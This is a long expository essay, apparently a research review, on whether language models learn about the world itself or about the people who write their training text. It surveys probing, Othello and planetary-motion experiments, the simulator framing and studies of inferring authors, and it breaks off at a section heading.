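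In the theorem, context means everything except the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. A language model normally reads many sentences before the current one, so it has some of the context that the theorem assumes is missing. It could get more from a photograph of the scene, or by asking the speaker a question. The ceiling also applies to people. Someone who finds "It took everything" on a scrap of paper can't reliably tell whether "it" was frost or hail. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can infer from an isolated utterance, which is much narrower than a limit on what a model can learn from a corpus.

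The experiments also test isolated utterances. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and about 20% of the 905,000 television subtitles in one test were missing one. The ceiling for identifying the intended pronoun from the subtitle alone was about 93%. A simple rule that copied any pronoun present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%. Six models with up to 14 billion parameters, three of them also trained on images, did little better. In another test, the models had to recover a colour from descriptions that players had written in a game, such as "Darkish red". The ceiling for getting reasonably close was 70%, and again no model exceeded it.

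### Colour, touch and smell

The way people use many colour words together may reveal how the colours relate, even though a phrase like "darkish red" does not identify a shade. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Abdou and colleagues that models recover some of the structure of colour perception from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues later reported that language models could predict people's sensory judgments across six modalities, including colour, pitch and taste.

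*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, with people on ratings of about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings covered non-sensory properties, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense or by moving a part of the body. The models matched people best on the non-sensory ratings, less well on the senses and worst on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision, which suggests that some of the gap comes from missing experience and not just from weak models.

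*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models on abstract concepts by repeating two experiments in which people list a concept's properties rather than rate it on a given scale. It found a large and consistent gap between the models and people, although related studies had shown that models can approximate people's emotional and sensory ratings. A model may thus learn how people would rate a concept without coming up with the same associations on its own.

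People blind from birth offer a human comparison, since they learn how things look partly from what others tell them. According to the studies that Xie and Alanwar review, they largely agree with sighted people about animals' shape, texture and size, and differ most about colour. Blind adults also share sighted people's understanding of why objects have the colours they do. However, blind people have touched cats and heard dogs, so these findings do not show what can be learned from words alone.

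How much a text-only learner can find out about a sense also depends on the language. In most of the 20 languages in one study, people found smells harder to put into words than anything they saw, heard, touched or tasted. English speakers tend to describe a smell by naming its source. Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, has about a dozen abstract words for smells, and its speakers name smells as consistently as they name colours. An English corpus probably contains less about how smells compare than about how colours compare, because its writers had fewer words for smells.

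All these experiments measure agreement with human perceivers. Violet and red light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see them as fairly similar and arrange the colours in a circle. A model that puts violet near red has learned something about human vision that it could not have derived from wavelengths alone. Ratings of how strongly people feel frost through the skin likewise reflect human perception. Text about colour also contains facts about other things. For example, many apples redden as they ripen, and someone who has never seen red can learn why.

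### Whether thought comes before language

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that text is the wrong place to start. He points out that mice and young children find their way around and handle objects without language. On his account, brains are built from the start to model their surroundings and predict the effects of actions, and language later extends this ability. He expects systems that begin with patterns in text to have uneven abilities. In December 2025, for instance, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult American high-school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders.

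Scores like these go out of date quickly. His more direct evidence comes from experiments in which people look at pictures of stacked blocks and judge whether the stacks will fall. In a study from January 2025, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that models trained on both text and images could name the colours of the blocks but matched people's judgments of stability poorly. An earlier program by Battaglia and Hamrick had matched those judgments closely by simulating the physics approximately. Tenenbaum and colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions of red and yellow stacks on a table, and asked people whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if somebody bumped the table. A language model translated each description into code for a simulation. The simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as simulations had in the version with pictures.

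The comparison shows that a physics simulation can make up for something the tested models lacked, but not that a model could never learn such physics from text. People had also written at least part of the simulation. Success was again measured against what people expected the blocks to do, rather than what real blocks would have done.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) suggest in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that language may help make human-like intelligence possible. In the talk *The Role of Language in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Lupyan explains that language gives people and machines ready-made abstractions that let them learn compact representations of the world. For example, a child who learns the word "frost" does not have to discover for herself that white grass and ice on a trough belong to the same category.

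Evidence from people supports part of each position. Xie and Alanwar report that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do algebra and reason about what others believe. Thought can evidently continue without language, but these people had used language for years before they lost it, so they provide little evidence of how they acquired those abilities. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without exact number words, can match two large sets of objects one to one, but fail when they have to remember the quantity.

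Tenenbaum accepts that language supplies almost everything people know beyond their own experience, and one of his group's prototypes relies on this. Participants read the results of contests such as canoe races and judge how strong a player is or how hard she tried. For each problem, a language model proposes in plain English how different factors might affect each other, for example that stronger athletes probably try harder. It then turns these proposals into a small program that calculates the probabilities. When the researchers added new facts, such as that a player had caught a stomach virus, the prototype's judgments were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning by itself. The program did the calculation, but the language model supplied the assumption that a virus weakens a rower, which it had learned from the writing of people who had noticed such effects.

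## The view that language models model human observers

Some researchers think that language models learn about the world mostly by learning about the people who describe it, as they do when they learn that a virus weakens a rower. Their argument has four steps.

1. What people write depends on what they believe and what they want.
2. Predicting their text well requires inferring those beliefs and aims.
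3. Training a network to predict text therefore builds representations of writers inside it.
4. The network reaches the world only through these representations, so its apparent knowledge of frost is really knowledge of people who knew about frost.

Each step is at least partly an empirical claim. The claim that text depends on beliefs and aims is fairly safe, although Andreas, who gave the view its best-known form, notes that training text also includes the output of automated processes and things people wrote for no particular purpose. Whether prediction requires inferring a writer's state of mind depends on how well cruder methods can predict text. A model can predict "America" after "the United States of" without representing the writer. The claim about training is that a network learns to represent writers when doing so would improve its predictions. Researchers can check this with probes,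 and by altering a network's internal activity to see whether its text changes. The last step is the hardest to test, because someone who knows about frost and someone who knows only what growers say about it will mostly produce the same sentences.

### Writers, characters, cameras and copies

Andreas describes writing with a standard philosophical model of action. A person has beliefs *B* about the state of the world and desires *D* about its future. Together these lead to an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*:

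(*B*, *D*) ~ p(agent), *I* ~ p(*I* | *B*, *D*), *U* ~ p(*U* | *I*).

Andreas claims that a language model, though trained only on utterances, sometimes infers an approximate and partial version of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions from the text so far, and that these inferences influence the text it generates. One of his examples is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so to finish the sentence the model has to infer what else a person with that belief would think rather than repeat a common opinion. Andreas attributes beliefs only to the particular writer that the context suggests, and holds that a model trained on people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole.

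The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022 that a language model is a simulator. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains, a GPT model determines how a text unfolds under the rules and genres of language, much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold. The network does not share the plans of a villain in the text, and will continue the story just as readily with his arrest. Janus tells of a user who got a dumb answer to a question, then got a smart one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. Andreas is mainly concerned with the person who wrote the text, whereas a simulator can run several characters at once, none of whom has to be the text's author.

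Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process that turns the world into training data, including what people post online, what a program collects and what the filters remove. They doubt that a highly capable model could represent only the author of a text, since what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They expect it to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant things more roughly, because details about distant things improve its predictions less.

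The camera comparison also implies that a prompt mentioning a frost establishes only that somebody wrote about a frost, and the model has to infer the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt includes a report that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but if its information includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there has been an earthquake.

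Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, emphasizes the human mind most. His essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) suggests that language models copy the results of human learning from the traces it leaves in text. He offers this as an alternative to the inference that, because the models acquire mind-like abilities by a simple method, the human mind may acquire them by a similar one. He calls training "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". His title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* places GPT in a deeper cave, where it can only hear the prisoners talk about the shadows. Taniguchi's collective predictive coding gives a whole society the role that Levine gives to individual minds.

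Levine's essay uses this idea to explain why models that predict video had not matched language models. A video model has to learn on its own that the world contains objects and that some of them break when they fall, while a language model learns those concepts from text written by people who already have them. The gap was real, and Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) described it in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, writing that language models had had a large effect on the world while video generation was mostly limited to entertainment. Quartz later described systems that generate explorable worlds, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, as a side bet for the industry.

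Video models may lag behind language models for other reasons. A few seconds of video contain far more data than a page of text, and most of it, such as the exact movement of every leaf, is irrelevant to anything a user would ask. Companies have also spent much more on language models. If video models catch up, Levine will lose this evidence, but that would not show that language models learn in some other way.

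### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested his two claims in a world small enough to check, made up of simple propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. A program generates an encyclopedia from these beliefs. For each article, it picks one of the three types at random and lists propositions that an author of that type believes.

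Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, to predict them. The articles had no author labels. Of the new articles the trained network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the even split in the original encyclopedia. A network that had learned only the overall frequency of each proposition would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article.

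Next, Andreas trained a probe on the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article. The probe identified the type of author correctly in 98% of new articles, which is probably close to the best possible accuracy. If the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then an O-type author keeps to a single set for all five propositions by chance one time in 16. An A-type author always keeps to the A set, so the best guess in those cases is wrong. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, the best possible accuracy is 1 − (1/3 × 1/16) = 97.9%.

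Finally, he set the network's starting state to its average state over A-type articles. It then wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time and as an O-type author the rest of the time, although nobody had trained it to be controlled this way. The network had therefore learned to represent authors, and the representation affected what it wrote.

The experiment cannot show whether a model learns about the world by modeling the writers who observe it, because the articles in this encyclopedia are not based on observations of any world. The articles would be exactly the same if the A-type authors were right about everything and the B-type authors were wrong.

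The other experiments that Andreas discusses use real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. A reviewer's attitude is simple to represent, but it is clearly a fact about the writer.

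A 2021 study by Li and colleagues is more ambiguous. Their models processed text adventures and descriptions of laboratory procedures. Using probes on the models' internal activity, the researchers could determine, with up to 97% accuracy, facts such as whether a beaker was full, even when the text only implied them. After they edited this activity to mark a beaker as empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as a representation of somebody's belief about the beaker, but it could just as well represent the beaker itself. The two interpretations predict the same text when the writer is right about the beaker's contents.

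### What models can tell about a writer

Larger models can infer a good deal about real people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight traits. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves after reading the same comments, seeing which forums they came from and sometimes searching the web, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. When software removed place names and other identifying details from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, so it must also have used less direct clues. In an example from the paper, someone complains of getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 uses the fact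 that drivers commonly make that manoeuvre in Melbourne to conclude that the writer lives there.

Some of this information is present in a network's internal activity before anyone asks for it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) sampled less than 0.2% of the internal values of a Qwen model that had processed comments from a synthetic dataset with 300 fictional authors. A probe using only those values estimated the authors' ages with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. The result does not show that the model uses an author's age to predict the next word.

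Current models can often name the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the names of those who wrote each one had ever been public. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. (With full internet access, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a model can do in one automated search what would take a human investigator hours.)

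When language models identify who wrote a paper, they do much more than recognise its subject. Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the main text and asked who wrote it, the model was right 76% of the time.

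A language model's success at identifying who wrote a text depends heavily on having read that person's writing before. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of a set of Reddit comments. It named the user correctly all five times for 92.7% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated as completely unfamiliar. Most of this ability is closer to recognising a familiar person's writing than to working out what a stranger thinks.

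The same knowledge also helps a model imitate particular writers. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked the model who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 45% of the 166 users whom it rated familiar and had recognised from their real comments. It did so for none of the 149 users whom it rated unfamiliar and had not recognised. This fits Andreas's claim that what a model infers about a writer also shapes its output, although people might not have found the imitations convincing.

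A model reading a stranger's text has to rely on what similar writers are usually like. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three students' handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, while the 45-year-old had written about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, but DeepSeek V4 matched only 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The weaker models usually assigned the formal answer to one of the adults. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, even the best model estimated the 17-year-old's age correctly only a third of the time.

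Lee chose only three texts, all because they went against the stereotype, so they cannot show how often models make this mistake. They illustrate how a model can predict well on average with little information about the individual writer. If formal writers are usually older, treating formality as a sign of age lowers the model's loss over millions of pages, but it leads the model to overestimate the age of a teenager who writes formally to impress a teacher.

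Personality seems harder to infer than age or location. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read a person's Facebook posts and answer a 60-question personality test as that person. The models' answers were not consistently closer to the person's real scores than when they took the test without the posts, and longer selections of posts did not reliably help. GPT-4 did better when the researchers gave it the scores and asked it to answer accordingly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It could evidently imitate a personality described to it but had trouble inferring one from the posts, perhaps because they revealed little about personality.

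All these studies test for the writer's traits or name, which are easier to score than beliefs and aims. In most of them, researchers also asked the model explicitly about the writer. This shows that the model can produce such information on request, but not that it relies on a representation of the writer whenever it predicts a word.

### Why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that learning from human text need not limit a model to human ability, because predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write one entry, a person picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and must factor it to predict "89". With larger primes, factoring becomes far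 harder than multiplying.

A person can misspell a word without knowing he is about to, but someone predicting his text has to anticipate the misspelling. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to play him with all his mistakes. Her performance would not show that she is equally prone to them. He also notes that scientists writing the results section of a paper can look at what happened in the experiment, while the predictor has to anticipate it.

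A table of measurements shows how much of this work concerns the writer and how much concerns the world. In an imagined example, an observer at a weather station near the orchard reads a thermometer each morning in April 1887 and records the night's lowest temperature in whole degrees Celsius. A newspaper prints the table, and a model has to predict the entry for one night. At first, the 20 values from −5 to 14 all seem equally likely. Like many people who read instruments, the observer favours certain digits, and 80% of his entries are even. The earlier entries and a printed remark about clear skies would let a good forecaster narrow the temperature to four equally likely values, −4 to −1. The model's average loss depends on whether it has learned the observer's habit, how to forecast the temperature, both or neither.

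| What the model has learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Neither the observer's habit nor the weather | 3.00 |
| Only the observer's habit | 2.80 |
| Only the weather | 1.39 |
| Both | 1.19 |

Knowing the observer's habit saves about 0.2, and knowing the weather saves 1.6. The observer needed no knowledge of weather because he could read the thermometer, but the model can't read it, so predicting his figures requires that knowledge. If he had copied the previous day's figure instead of reading the thermometer, knowing that he did so would have been enough to predict what he wrote.

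Several readers objected in the comments below Yudkowsky's post. One wrote that the title and conclusion describe what GPT models are, but the argument concerns only the task developers train them on. Another pointed out that ordinary human tasks aren't capped at human ability either, since more intelligent people do better at them. Some also questioned how much one can conclude from the lowest possible loss, since a particular network may never get near it. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a human in many ways and would obviously fail to factor large numbers.

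These objections do not refute his main point, that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the people it learns from. The primes alone do not show how far a given network improves.

### When a model of the observer needs a model of the world

The weather table also casts doubt on the claim that a model learns about the world only through the people who wrote its training text. If an observer keeps track of the temperature, a model can hardly predict his entries well without also tracking the temperature.

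A model might still get by with a record of what observers tend to say. Take the orchard from the earlier calculation, with frost on one night in five and growers who judge it correctly nine times in ten. A model that treats the growers as unconnected gives each of them a 0.26 probability of saying "frost". If one grower has just said it, the probability of frost rises to 0.69, as before, and the probability that his neighbour will say the same rises to

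0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65.

With two growers, a model could store how often they agree without representing frost at all, but this approach requires many more numbers as growers are added. Ten growers can give 1,024 different combinations of verdicts, and a model that stored a probability for each would need 1,023 numbers. If the growers err independently, a model could instead use one hidden variable that is either on or off and functions as a representation of frost. This model needs only 21 numbers, even if some growers are more reliable than others, because it stores how often the variable is on and two error rates for each grower.

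When a network has limited capacity, training favors representing the world that the writers of its text share, because this is the most compact way to account for their agreement. The network still learns only what their reports have in common, including any mistake they all make.

This reasoning applies best when many people describe the same thing, their descriptions depend on its details, and the model repeatedly encounters new combinations it could not have memorised. Often one of these conditions is missing. A letter of condolence reads much the same whatever the person died of, and a horoscope does not depend on the reader's future. A model can learn the capital of France as a stock phrase. It may need only a rough representation of a distant event that barely affects the writer, as Hubinger and colleagues expect.

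A language model can sometimes predict a text best by learning a false theory. If a medieval astronomer calculated a table of planetary positions from Earth-centred astronomy, a model would predict his numbers best by learning that system, errors included. If he measured the positions in the sky, the model would eventually predict them better by learning the real orbits and something about his instruments. A model trained on both kinds of table would do best by learning both systems and inferring which kind of table it was predicting.

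Andreas gives an example of this from a 2022 GPT-3 model. In the prompt, someone named Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop at the same moment in a vacuum chamber. In one version Pat was a physicist, and the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. In another, Pat had never seen the demonstration, and the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, adding that this was incorrect because a vacuum has no air resistance. The demonstration is famous, usually with a feather instead of a leaf, so the model may have adapted text from its training data. The same model could also contradict a narrator. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", it added that she had always made it when the narrator was a child. In the Pat example, though, it distinguished the physics from the novice's mistaken belief and used both to complete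 the story.

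## The view that language models model the world

If storing one fact about frost is the most compact way to predict what ten growers write, training should push a network to store it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks do this, and researchers first have to agree on what would count as doing so. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) complain of heated debates in which nobody could tell what the two sides were arguing about, and propose a definition that experiments can test.

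### A definition and its conditions

Suppose the world is in some state *w*. An observation process α turns that state into data, and the first part of a network, *f*, turns the data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a simplified description of the world, φ(*w*), and a function *g* that recovers this description from the activity:

*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*) for every state *w*.

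In practice the two sides only have to match closely. In the orchard example, α covers everything that happened between the cold night and the web page. The description φ(*w*) could be 1 if there was a frost and 0 otherwise, and *g* would be a formula that computes the same value from the network's activity after it processes the page.

Both φ and *g* have to be simple. If *g* could be any function, it could do the inferring itself, and a network that merely passed its input along would qualify. The description should also be understandable to people, or any pattern in the activity would count as describing something. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases.

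| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the description straight from the input | Every page about a frost contains the word "frost", so counting the word would be enough |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets the description from the output | The network's only task is to answer "frost" or "no frost", so its activity has to contain the answer |
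| Causal | The description in the activity determines some aspect of the output | The activity matches the frost, but the part of the network that produces text never uses it |

The first condition is easy to fail. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a long enough run of readings of one changing quantity usually contains the state of the whole system behind it. A network trained on such readings might therefore seem to have worked out the hidden parts of the system when its input already contained them.

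The definition does not require a network to simulate the effects of possible actions. It allows for "local" world models, which work only for some inputs, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect a general-purpose system to have local models at most. Correct answers are not enough to meet the definition, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table.

The definition also covers facts about people, such as a farmer's opinion, as well as physical facts, such as frost. Its worked example is the unit in Radford's network that tracked whether an Amazon review was positive, and the description in that case is the reviewer's mood. People are part of the world, so a model of observers counts as a world model. To find out whether a network represents the frost, the farmer's opinion or both, a researcher has to specify a separate φ for each and look for cases where the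 two differ.

### Reading the state and changing it

Researchers usually look for *g* by training a probe. To find out whether a network represents latitude, they run thousands of place names through it and record its activity at the end of each name, which in a small modern model is about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Software chooses the weights *b* that minimise

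‖*y* − *Ab*‖² + λ‖*b*‖²,

where *A* contains the recorded activity, with one row per place, and *y* contains the true latitudes. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The researchers then test the probe on new names. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average.

A good score shows that the network's activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can run a stronger test by changing the activity. If they change it from "frost" to "no frost" and the network starts to write about a good cider year, the activity is helping to produce the text.

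### Othello without a board

Much of this research began with an experiment on Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small GPT network to predict the moves. The network received only the squares in order of play, such as "C4", without any information about colours, captures or rules.

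After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes for the colour of each square were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes that were themselves small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time, against about 25% on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68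 for the network's original predictions. The average was 0.06 in another 1,000 cases where the altered board could never occur in a legal game, and so could not have appeared in training.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they tested whether a disc was black or white, while the network tracks whether it belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate, and simply adding one of the probes' directions to the network's activity changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method had. The network's representation of the board did not explain all its predictions, though. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps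 because most of the board is full by then and a shortcut is enough.

*Emergent World Representations* is good evidence against the idea that a network can learn about the world only by modelling somebody who describes it. A program chose the Othello moves at random, so there were no beliefs or aims behind them. Experiments with chess have given similar results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also concludes that language models trained on Othello learn the game's rules and do not merely memorise patterns. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the list of moves has no mistakes or omissions and determines the board exactly. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues used games from human tournaments instead, the network's predictions also depended on many discs that did not affect which moves were legal. They attribute this to the players' strategy, so that network had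 apparently learned something about the players as well as the board.

### What a network concludes from a few examples

A network might contain a board and still not rely on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by measuring inductive bias, meaning what a learner tends to conclude from limited data. Their simplest world is a line with two to five positions. A walker starts at one end and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put, and a network learns to predict lists of these moves. The researchers then gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 labelled lists and had it label others. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores:

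R-IB = P(same predicted label | same position)

D-IB = 1 − P(same predicted label | different positions)

R-IB and D-IB are rescaled so that an uninformed network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The scores were high for short lines and fell as the researchers added positions. At five positions, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but this is weak evidence that the networks tracked the walker, because staying put is always legal.

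On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves, as if they kept only the information about the board that they needed. Training on games still helped when the researchers trained the transformer further to judge which colour had more discs. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training on games.

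These results are compatible with the successful edits. A network can represent each square well enough to find legal moves without treating the whole board as a unit that should get its own arbitrary label. It may also track the order of the moves, and a few labelled examples are not enough to show whether the labels depend on the board or on that order.

In the paper's other main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary motion using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also gave the transformer similar training on thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for a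 formula that matched its force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on the distance. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

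Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. After training, it had learned their arrangement only roughly (R² of 0.86), which makes distances hard to work out and forces harder still. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors. They also varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

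Newton's laws explain the difference. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network with just two positions has everything in this formula except the force, so it has to work that out. One with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue around it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The networks that did this predicted better, so the training gave them no reason to look for forces.

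A network that represents the planets' orbits as ellipses fails a test for Newton's laws, but it has still modelled something about the solar system. Liu and colleagues had to know which quantities to look for, and they used a simpler version of the task. Their result shows that a transformer can learn to represent force when its design encourages it, but not that transformers generally will.

Small networks like these can show what next-token prediction can produce, and that accurate prediction does not guarantee any particular world model, but they are a poor guide to what a large language model contains. A large model has trained on physics textbooks and on text about tides, satellites and falling apples, so a law of gravity would help it predict far more than one kind of orbit. It may also be able to state the law without applying it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini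 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without telling them that these numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other moments were mostly poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of location and time inside ordinary language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models, then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each figure's year of death. On names not used to train the probes, the largest model's R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. For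 locations within New York City, many of them obscure, it was only 0.36. They also found a single "time neuron" in a smaller model. Fixing its activity at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own map. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still draw a good map by learning a typical location for each country, but the knowledge of where countries are would then be in the probe rather than the model. To check, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place, which they call weak evidence that the model has a map of its own. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the map may not count as learned, because simple counts of which words appear together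 already contain a rough one.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of 300 numbers, one list per word, calculated from the words that tend to appear nearby. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. With one widely used set of vectors, the probe reached an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. The vectors of eastern places, for example, are closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors of western places are closer to those of American universities.

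Most of Llama-2's lead came from putting places in the right country. Always answering with the average location of the places in the correct country would score about 0.96, which is better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for the word vectors. Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These nearly matched Llama-2 on years of death (0.80 against 0.82), but on places their typical error was about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2. The article vectors had an advantage because each belongs to a known person or place, while Llama-2 has to identify the person or place from a name. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of a probe's training, neither Llama-2 nor any of the vectors gave useful predictions for it.

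An accurate probe is therefore much weaker evidence of an internal map than it seemed in 2023. Llama-2 may still contain some geography that the word vectors lack. After Barenholtz removed all information about countries from Llama-2's activity, a new probe could still order places within a country, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude, and the word vectors accounted for only part of this. The largest model in this comparison had seven billion parameters, so larger models may have better maps.

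*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where such patterns come from. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that this regularity makes word vectors arrange the months in a circle, and a similar regularity accounts for the latitudes and longitudes that probes recover. The circle remains even when every sentence that mentions two months together is removed, because a hidden variable also affects many other words. For months, that variable is presumably the season. December and January both appear near "snow" because it snows in both months, at least where most of the writers live. Since word associations partly record the world, a map derived from them can represent more than relationships between words.

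### A map of the Earth or of what people write

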